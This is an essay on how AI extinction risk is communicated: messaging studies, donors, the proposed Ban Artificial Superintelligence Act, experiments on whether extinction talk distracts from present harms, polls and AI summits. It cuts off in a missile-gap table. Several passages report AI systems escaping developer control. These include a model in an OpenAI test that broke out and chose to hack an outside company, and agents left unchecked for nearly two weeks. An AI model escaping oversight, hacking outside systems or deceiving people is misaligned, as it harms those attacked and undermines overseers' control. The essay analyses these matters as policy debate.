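Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and had to pick the most and least compelling, so they could not rate every message highly.

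Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children also scored the most consistently, so campaigners could expect any of them to do well. Messages about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

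The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that a warning of extinction has no effect, or that a warning about jobs would get anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of job loss as a political matter. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues still advised campaigners to start with jobs and children. They argued that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledged that they had no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

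Safety campaigners plan to use concern about present harms to get laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against a model that helped terrorists or escaped its developer's control.

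This is strategic framing in Entman's sense, because the campaigners would emphasise one part of the subject to win a remedy they want largely for another reason. It is not necessarily dishonest, since the harms to children are real, the campaigners published their plan, and members of most political coalitions want the same law for different reasons. The campaigners would be using present harms to advance their campaign against extinction, whereas experiments have tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

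The plan is better suited to protecting children than jobs. Testing a chatbot before release might well protect a vulnerable teenager, but nothing in the plan would stop an employer from replacing its staff with a safe, thoroughly audited model. Workers who joined the campaign to protect their jobs could still lose their jobs even if every law in the plan passed.

Trippenbach and colleagues were also somewhat lax about accuracy. They explained that people judge an event to be more common when they can easily remember an example, and considered vivid stories of present harm useful "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners who followed this advice could exaggerate a present harm as easily as a future one. Trippenbach and colleagues did foresee that legislators might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, and that the industry might dismiss the whole campaign as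 a moral panic. Exaggeration would make that dismissal more likely.

### Who pays for the alarm

Legislators may listen more closely to a warning from their own staff than to one from a campaigner. In October 2023 Politico reported that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics worried that the fellows would draw attention from present harms to existential risk, and would favour licensing rules that protected the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

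Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and says it exists to bring technical knowledge into a government that needs more of it. Government does need more, because a congressional office without its own technical expert has to rely on the companies' experts.

A donor can influence policy without instructing the fellows it funds, just as a company can by sponsoring sincere sceptics. If most applicants for a fellowship already worry about extinction, the offices where the fellows work will hear about it more often. Politico documented who paid for the fellows, but that does not show that any bill would have been different without them.

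The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, is unusually rich for a campaign group. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. That is more than five times the $125 million that Leading the Future received from its main donors. However, the institute can spread its money over many years and also works on other dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

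With an endowment of this size, the institute does not need money from the companies it criticises. It also depends less on its own supporters. It could carry on if they stopped believing it, whereas a group that relies on small donations would have to change course or shrink.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When the bill appeared, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the first part of the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability. The change matters because the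 earlier wording would have covered AI that only matched human abilities.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release a model. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors called the "corporate death penalty".

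Officials would need to recognise a superintelligence to enforce the ban. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, had already argued in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that no clear test separates superintelligence from current systems. He thought a ban could work only if it stopped all related research and took the leading models off the market.

To get around this, the bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Officials could test for these abilities more easily than for superintelligence, but a list of abilities that can be tested for today is likely to include some that AI already has.

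In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that the bill would outlaw existing systems. The bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another of the listed traits.

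The objection is correct about the wording Schlangen quoted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill does not qualify the word "automate". Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It presumably would not pause a program that only reads X-rays, but it probably would pause the general-purpose models that most people think of as AI.

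Reason also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who ignored a known risk that a model had one of the traits might therefore be prosecuted even if they hadn't wanted to build anything dangerous.

The claim in the article's headline, that the bill criminalises today's AI for what future AI might do, was less fair. A model that can help design a nerve agent is already dangerous, whether or not it ever leads to superintelligence, and Congress could restrict that ability for that reason alone. The bill instead treats every trait as a step towards the same extreme outcome and imposes the same ban on all of them, even though a model that can bluff at poker needs very different rules from one that can help build a bomb.

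How much the extreme outcome should shape the law depends partly on whether AI is likely to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separated several claims that people often run together. Power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, but that does not mean the AI would pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad wrote that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. He concluded that the leading arguments fail to establish the strongest claim, that AI would seek power to a catastrophic extent.

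To support his argument, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when given a task and internet access. Thorstad's argument also applies to only part of the bill. The ban covers any AI capable of overthrowing a government, whatever its goals, and such a system would be dangerous if it obeyed the wrong person.

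Sanders and Casar relied more on recent events than on theories about AI's goals. Their announcement said OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its 1,000 agents were doing. All three had also promised in some form to stop or delay their work if they could not make it safe, but Sanders and Casar said none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

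Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

Kaplan gave a much less alarming account of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks as part of a test, and once the model got out, it finished the task and reported its results. The sponsors' announcement left out details like these, which make the incident look more like a careless experiment than a rebellion. But Kaplan mentioned only briefly that the model had itself decided to break into an outside company.

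Some advocates of strict rules also opposed the ban. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported a new agency and thought a pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but rejected a permanent ban that applied only to the United States. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would apply even without them. Marcus also noticed that Sanders's social media post promoted only a "defensible subset" of the bill. The post asked for a pause and did not mention the permanent ban.

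Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". His group had reason to worry that the bill might take time and goodwill from legislation that could pass. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

It may also make the next proposal look moderate. By November Casar was suggesting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. But Reason pointed out that the original bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Casar would still have to decide which research uses of AI to ban, and companies already use AI for much of their research.

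### Predictions that miss their dates

A warning with a date gets more attention than one without, but people can also see when it turns out to be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and in 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Although his prediction was about jobs, critics can easily use it against his later warnings about extinction.

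Predictions of catastrophe are harder to score. Suppose a campaigner correctly puts the risk at 10% a year. The chance of getting through five years safely is then 0.9^5, or about 59%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be the most likely outcome and only weak evidence against the campaigner's estimate. But people who remember the forecast as "AI will kill us within five years" will think it was wrong.

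Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, was more worried about what people do before the predicted date. If superintelligence failed to appear by then, governments and investors would already have taken money from clean energy, education and climate monitoring to pursue it. Donovan was criticising the technology's promoters, but a false alarm could do similar harm. Congress might create a department to deal with a danger that was decades away, and then find the department difficult to close.

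Dario Amodei thinks alarm about AI has already backfired. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the "least sensible voices" became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his view, this made a backlash inevitable, and by 2025 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities than its risks.

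The timing fits, but there are other explanations. Investors had fought SB 1047 with a well-financed campaign, and a president who opposed strict AI rules took office in January 2025. If sensational warnings had put the public off, polls should show it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at about 60% in various polls, though some other surveys suggested worry about AI's harms was declining. Any backlash was probably stronger among politicians than among voters.

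Amodei also has an interest in this story, since it makes the head of an AI company look like the reasonable person who warns about AI. In January he wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger, but by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He could argue that the attack on Hugging Face had provided that evidence in the meantime, though the people he had criticised could point out that they had asked for a slowdown three years earlier.

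### Waiting for proof

The campaigners' best defence is Baum's point that proof of the danger might come too late. An unnecessary one-year pause would delay new medicines and products by a year, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent. Amodei's advice to wait for stronger evidence is therefore sensible only if that evidence comes before a catastrophe.

Suppose a one-year pause would cost $200 billion and would eliminate a 1% chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected loss from not pausing is $500 billion, so Congress should impose the pause. Now suppose that three out of four such disasters would give enough warning for the government to stop them at little cost. The expected loss from waiting falls to $125 billion, so Congress should wait. People who agree about the size and likelihood of the disaster can therefore disagree about the pause if they expect different amounts of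 warning.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. AI systems broke their restrictions without killing anyone, and the companies found out and told the public, which is roughly how a useful warning should work. OpenAI's delay of nearly two weeks is less reassuring, because a more capable system could do far more damage in that time.

This defence supports a pause much better than a permanent ban. A pause does limited harm and can end once researchers know more. A permanent ban would give up whatever good a superintelligence might do, and Kaplan argued that advanced AI could help protect humanity from other threats to its survival, such as new viruses and asteroid strikes. Congress could repeal the ban if someone showed that superintelligence was safe, but the bill would make building one a crime, so researchers would have to make the case without testing one.

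## Whether talk of extinction reduces public concern about present harms

Many critics object to extinction warnings mainly because they think worrying about superintelligence makes the public less concerned about the biased decisions, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. This distraction hypothesis is a prediction about public opinion, so researchers can test it more directly than accusations about anyone's motives.

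### The accusation

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation and excluding other communities.

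Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, were more direct in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The real harms they listed included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that cheats workers of wages. Bender made a similar argument in May 2026, telling the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

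Lennard (2026) repeated the accusation in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, days after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development. She thought it hardly mattered whether they believed their warnings, because talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also found the timing suspicious, since Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

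Scholars were making this complaint before ChatGPT existed. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reported interviews with 25 of them from the summer of 2020. The scholars disliked stories in which a superintelligent machine takes over and stories in which AI solves every problem, and thought both kinds distracted people from what the technology could do. Everyday subjects, such as care for the elderly, got less coverage because they were less sensational and so attracted less advertising money. The interviews are good evidence of what experts believed about the public, but the public may have thought differently.

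### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the accusation as a formal argument so that they could check each part:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing that they should regulate themselves. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. Political leaders concentrate on laws about future AI.
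2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the alarm. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down, so technology executives would probably be influential even if nobody mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cited Google as evidence that companies still attend to present harms. Its chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and the company took the feature offline. That example is weak, because any company would respond to a public embarrassment,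 whatever risks it usually discussed.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that one danger gains attention at the other's expense. If that premise is false, all four effects could occur without reducing concern about present harms. New investment could pay for work on both dangers, and extinction warnings might frighten a legislator into regulating today's models more strictly. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean up their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that a waste of effort. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the logic for themselves.

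Neither premise addresses whether a distraction would be bad, and experiments can't settle that because they can only measure whether concern moves, not where it ought to be. Price and Connelly (2023) argued in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the journal Nature, that influential institutions should consider the consequences of being wrong, and that Nature had not done so when it told people to stop talking about extinction. Moving some concern away from present harms might correct a distortion instead of creating one if the risk of extinction is substantial, but even a small shift is a waste if the risk is negligible.

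### Testing the effect of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

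Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up two things, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (the chance that something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In June they asked about all three.

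People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction hypothesis is correct, these readers should also have become less concerned about present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference after reading extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
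|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects had been absent, three or four results would have been significant by chance on average, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to make the test stricter.

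Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the first is significant after adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to be a good reason for ignoring it. There is more reason to doubt the fall because it did not recur in June, when a larger group answered the same question on the same scale.

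The two experiments differed, however. In May, half the participants were British, and every participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each type of outcome. Participants in June rated all the statements. The headlines may have distracted only some people, or distracted them from only some harms. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points.

The June result does not prove that the effect on impact was zero either. A p-value of 0.45 before adjustment puts the estimate of +0.11 about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4.

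The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings in June suggests that a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. Smaller falls remain possible, so the paper's title, which says the narratives "do not distract", slightly overstates the evidence on small effects. The narratives are very unlikely to cause a large, immediate distraction among Americans like those in the June experiment.

One result is a reason to treat all the ratings with some caution. In June, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential catastrophes than present harms, and that catastrophes were less likely, yet they rated the impact of both about equally. Anyone who took the question literally should have rated the end of humanity far above the spread of misinformation. Some participants may have been expressing general unease instead of comparing the size of the two harms.

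### What the experiments could not test

Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard warnings of extinction for years. Research on agenda-setting is mostly about what happens when the news emphasises a subject for weeks or months. Repetition might gradually displace other concerns, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them.

The ratings also let participants avoid choosing between risks. Someone could rate every danger nine out of ten, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a foundation has a limited budget. Zhu's work on competing issues concerned this kind of scarcity. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank AI's risks in the first two experiments, which forces a choice, but they based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

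The headlines were in a newspaper style, but Lennard was complaining about warnings from billionaires who sell AI. People who know that a warning comes from Sam Altman may take it more seriously because he has seen the technology, or less seriously because he profits from it. Either way, the warning could affect their concern about present harms differently from a newspaper-style headline.

The experiments also recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, but Hanna and Bender were mainly worried about regulators, who decide which complaints to investigate first. A regulator could neglect wage theft even if voters still cared about it.

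People who sign up for online surveys can differ greatly from the rest of the population. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives the extreme example of a poll anyone could join, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Such differences matter less when comparing two groups from the same website than when estimating how worried Americans are on average.

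### Searches and grants

Another approach is to look at what happened after warnings of extinction became common. Swoboda and colleagues relied on a late-2023 analysis that compared web searches, grants and new policies before and after that spring's wave of warnings. The analyst worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

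Google searches for most present harms, and for the people and organisations campaigning against them, were at least as common after the wave as before it. The analyst also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected these searches, allowing for general interest in AI. For most topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright was the exception that most clearly supported the distraction hypothesis. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount.

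These estimates are reliable only if nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. For example, a lawsuit by authors against an AI company could increase searches about copyright in a month when few people were reading about extinction. The estimates would then wrongly imply that talk of extinction reduces interest in copyright.

The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. It also increased its annual support for Hanna's institute. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The analysis also covered new policies, such as President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which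 dealt with bias and job loss as well as more extreme dangers.

All this evidence is also weaker because interest in AI was growing rapidly. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a week about AI before the warnings, 60 of them on present harms, and 400 a week afterwards, 120 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms would have doubled, while its share would have halved from 60% to 30%. A critic could cite the smaller share as evidence of distraction, even though a campaigner could call the doubled coverage progress. To settle the matter, they would need to know how many articles on present harms the newspapers would have published without the extinction warnings.

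### What Americans worried about in late 2026

September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and the executives called for a slowdown, was a tougher test than the spring of 2023. If such warnings quickly distract people, Americans should have become less worried about AI's effects on ordinary life.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 55% in March, a difference too small to mean much. In the September poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

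Two weeks later, pollsters asked Americans which of AI's possible effects they considered a "high risk". ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% chose the hacking of secure computer systems, 65% the elimination of many jobs, 62% the loss of people's ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% greater economic inequality. Even after a month of unusually prominent warnings, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, about half the share who saw a high risk of widespread job losses.

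The two polls also show that question wording matters a great deal. A campaigner could report that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival and a sceptic that only 33% see a high risk of extinction, and both would be honest. The first figure includes people who are "somewhat concerned" about something AI could "potentially" do, an answer someone could give while thinking extinction quite unlikely. The share who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very concerned, 38%, is closer to the other poll's 33%.

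Opposition to data centres, which Lennard thought the executives wanted people to forget, did not disappear either. About two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new ones, and voters later rejected them in November's local ballot measures. In *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, Park (2026) reported on a mid-October Pew survey of 5,273 adults. Expectations that AI would harm the environment and schools had risen sharply, mainly among young adults, and more people thought AI was moving too fast. There is no sign that the warnings stopped the opposition, though it might have grown faster without them.

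When pollsters let people choose several priorities, most want action on both kinds of danger. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten Americans thought protecting workers should be a high priority for the government, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. These answers have the same weakness as the ratings in the experiments, because nobody had to choose between the two goals.

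In a Quinnipiac University poll that forced a choice on a related question, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. But the question does not separate present harms from existential risks, since people could also use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon.

Many Americans distrust both the AI company leaders and the politicians who might tell them what to worry about. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues, and 49% chose neither party on AI, more than on any other issue, including corruption.

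Executives may dominate the conversation about AI, but most of the public does not trust them, and 86% want independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. This makes one part of Nature's argument less convincing. However, distrusting executives does not necessarily keep people from being distracted, since someone might distrust Altman and still be frightened that even he thinks AI could kill everyone.

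### Whether worries reinforce one another

Some people think talk of extinction increases concern about present harms. Someone who learns that AI can be dangerous in one way may become more suspicious of it in general.

The strongest experimental evidence that worries about extinction and present harms reinforce each other is Hoes and Gilardi's February result, in which people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. The increase was smaller in June and no longer significant after adjustment. The evidence that these worries reinforce each other is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that they compete, but not enough to be confident of either.

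The polls fit this view too. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, by 40% to 24%, according to ABC News. They were also more worried about inequality, by 66% to 36%, and about people losing the ability to make their own decisions, by 68% to 55%. If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI's dangers, Democrats' greater worry about extinction should have left them less worried about other dangers. But other differences between the parties could explain why Democrats were more worried about all three. President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Democrats worry more about inequality whatever causes it.

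Concern about AI has also grown during the years when extinction became a common topic. Roser notes that in 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Over the same period, AI went from a specialist subject to something many people use at work, so they also had far more experience of its faults.

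Some of the same remedies may also work for both present harms and extinction risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, Brauner and Chan argued that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The campaigners who plan to win safety laws by talking about jobs and children are relying on the same overlap.

At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI, wrote in 2025 that he had been wrong and had abandoned the argument more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the experiments tested, and distracting the groups that lobby for new policies. He no longer believed those groups had been distracted either, because campaigners against present harms and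 campaigners against extinction had often benefited from each other's work while mostly refusing to cooperate.

Even if worries about extinction and present harms reinforce each other, people who care about present harms may not get the policies they want. Voters who dislike AI in general give politicians a reason to act but little guidance on what to do first. A politician could satisfy many of these voters with a law on superintelligence that does nothing for someone police arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match.

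## How the warnings and the race with China changed governments' priorities

Governments can neglect a problem that voters still care about, so the effect of extinction warnings on policy needs its own evidence. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, made some early predictions that later events can test. He was then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and he told leaders to ask themselves three questions. Restated as predictions, they are:

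1. Concern about superintelligence will divert money, attention and political effort from problems AI already causes.
2. Governments will use it to justify policies with steep costs, such as extreme restrictions on China's access to chips.
3. It will move decisions into security forums, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

O'Shaughnessy thought the diversion had already begun. The White House had just negotiated voluntary safety promises with AI companies, but the promises covered only models more powerful than any that then existed. He also pointed out that Sam Altman had told Congress his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today".

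He thought that shortages of data and money might stall the technology, but progress has continued well past the point he had in mind. His predictions about governments don't depend on those doubts, however, since a minister could neglect biased software whether superintelligence was two years away or 50.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

O'Shaughnessy worried about a summit Britain was about to host, because its theme was "safety" and not democracy, privacy or jobs. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Three of the four opening discussions of risk were about the misuse of advanced AI, sudden leaps in its abilities and loss of control over it. The fourth was about its effects on society.

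Days earlier, more than 100 trade unions, charities and experts had signed an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They complained that it included a few large companies but marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most, such as people fired by algorithm. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, which both work on present harms, did attend. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, also challenged the agenda. She asked about a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?"

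Funding largely matched the agenda. Britain had set aside £100 million for the team that became its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In February 2024 it gave existing regulators £10 million to prepare for AI in the areas they already supervised. Comparing the two sums exaggerates the imbalance because those regulators also had their own budgets, but the comparison is some of the best evidence for O'Shaughnessy's first prediction.

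Legislation did not follow the agenda. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would not rush to regulate, and Britain passed no law on advanced AI. The Online Safety Act, which became law a week before the summit, made it a crime in England and Wales to share intimate deepfakes without consent. Ministers had been working on the act for years, so the summit was not responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act, in force from August 2024, addresses both kinds of danger. It bans practices such as social scoring and adds duties for developers of the most powerful models.

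### Paris and a change of name, 2025

The Paris summit in February 2025, the second after Bletchley, had a broader agenda that included jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Bletchley's critics had asked for a similar agenda, but investment got most of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, while a new foundation for public-interest AI started with $400 million.

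The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, although China signed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the summit had paid too little attention to the dangers of advanced AI and called it a "missed opportunity", the phrase the unions had used about Bletchley.

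Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had planned to study AI's effects on society, so this was a loss for people concerned about discrimination. The change partly confirms O'Shaughnessy's worry that security would crowd out civil rights. But it came when Britain's closest ally was mocking talk of safety, so alarm about superintelligence is not an obvious cause.

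In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office. Yet in May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The bill's sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, introduced it after a classmate made fake nude pictures of a 14-year-old girl in Texas, Cruz's state. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

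O'Shaughnessy's first prediction therefore fails for the best-known federal AI law of the period, which dealt with a present harm when Congress had passed nothing on superintelligence. The act is a narrow success, though, and does nothing for someone rejected by biased hiring software. The harm it addressed had sympathetic victims and a simple remedy, and opponents could hardly argue that banning deepfake pornography would help China.

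### How a race makes caution look like surrender

That last argument can be used against almost any rule that would slow AI development. Race framing presents AI as a contest between countries that the speaker's country must win. It usually works in three steps.

The speaker first describes a technology that would give its owner lasting dominance and says a rival is close to getting it. The evidence about the rival is scarce or secret, so the public has to trust officials who claim to know more. Finally, the speaker argues that overestimating the rival wastes money, while underestimating it could mean losing everything. Anyone who asks for more time to check the evidence or make the technology safer then seems willing to let the rival win.

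The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a well-documented example. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have.

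| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
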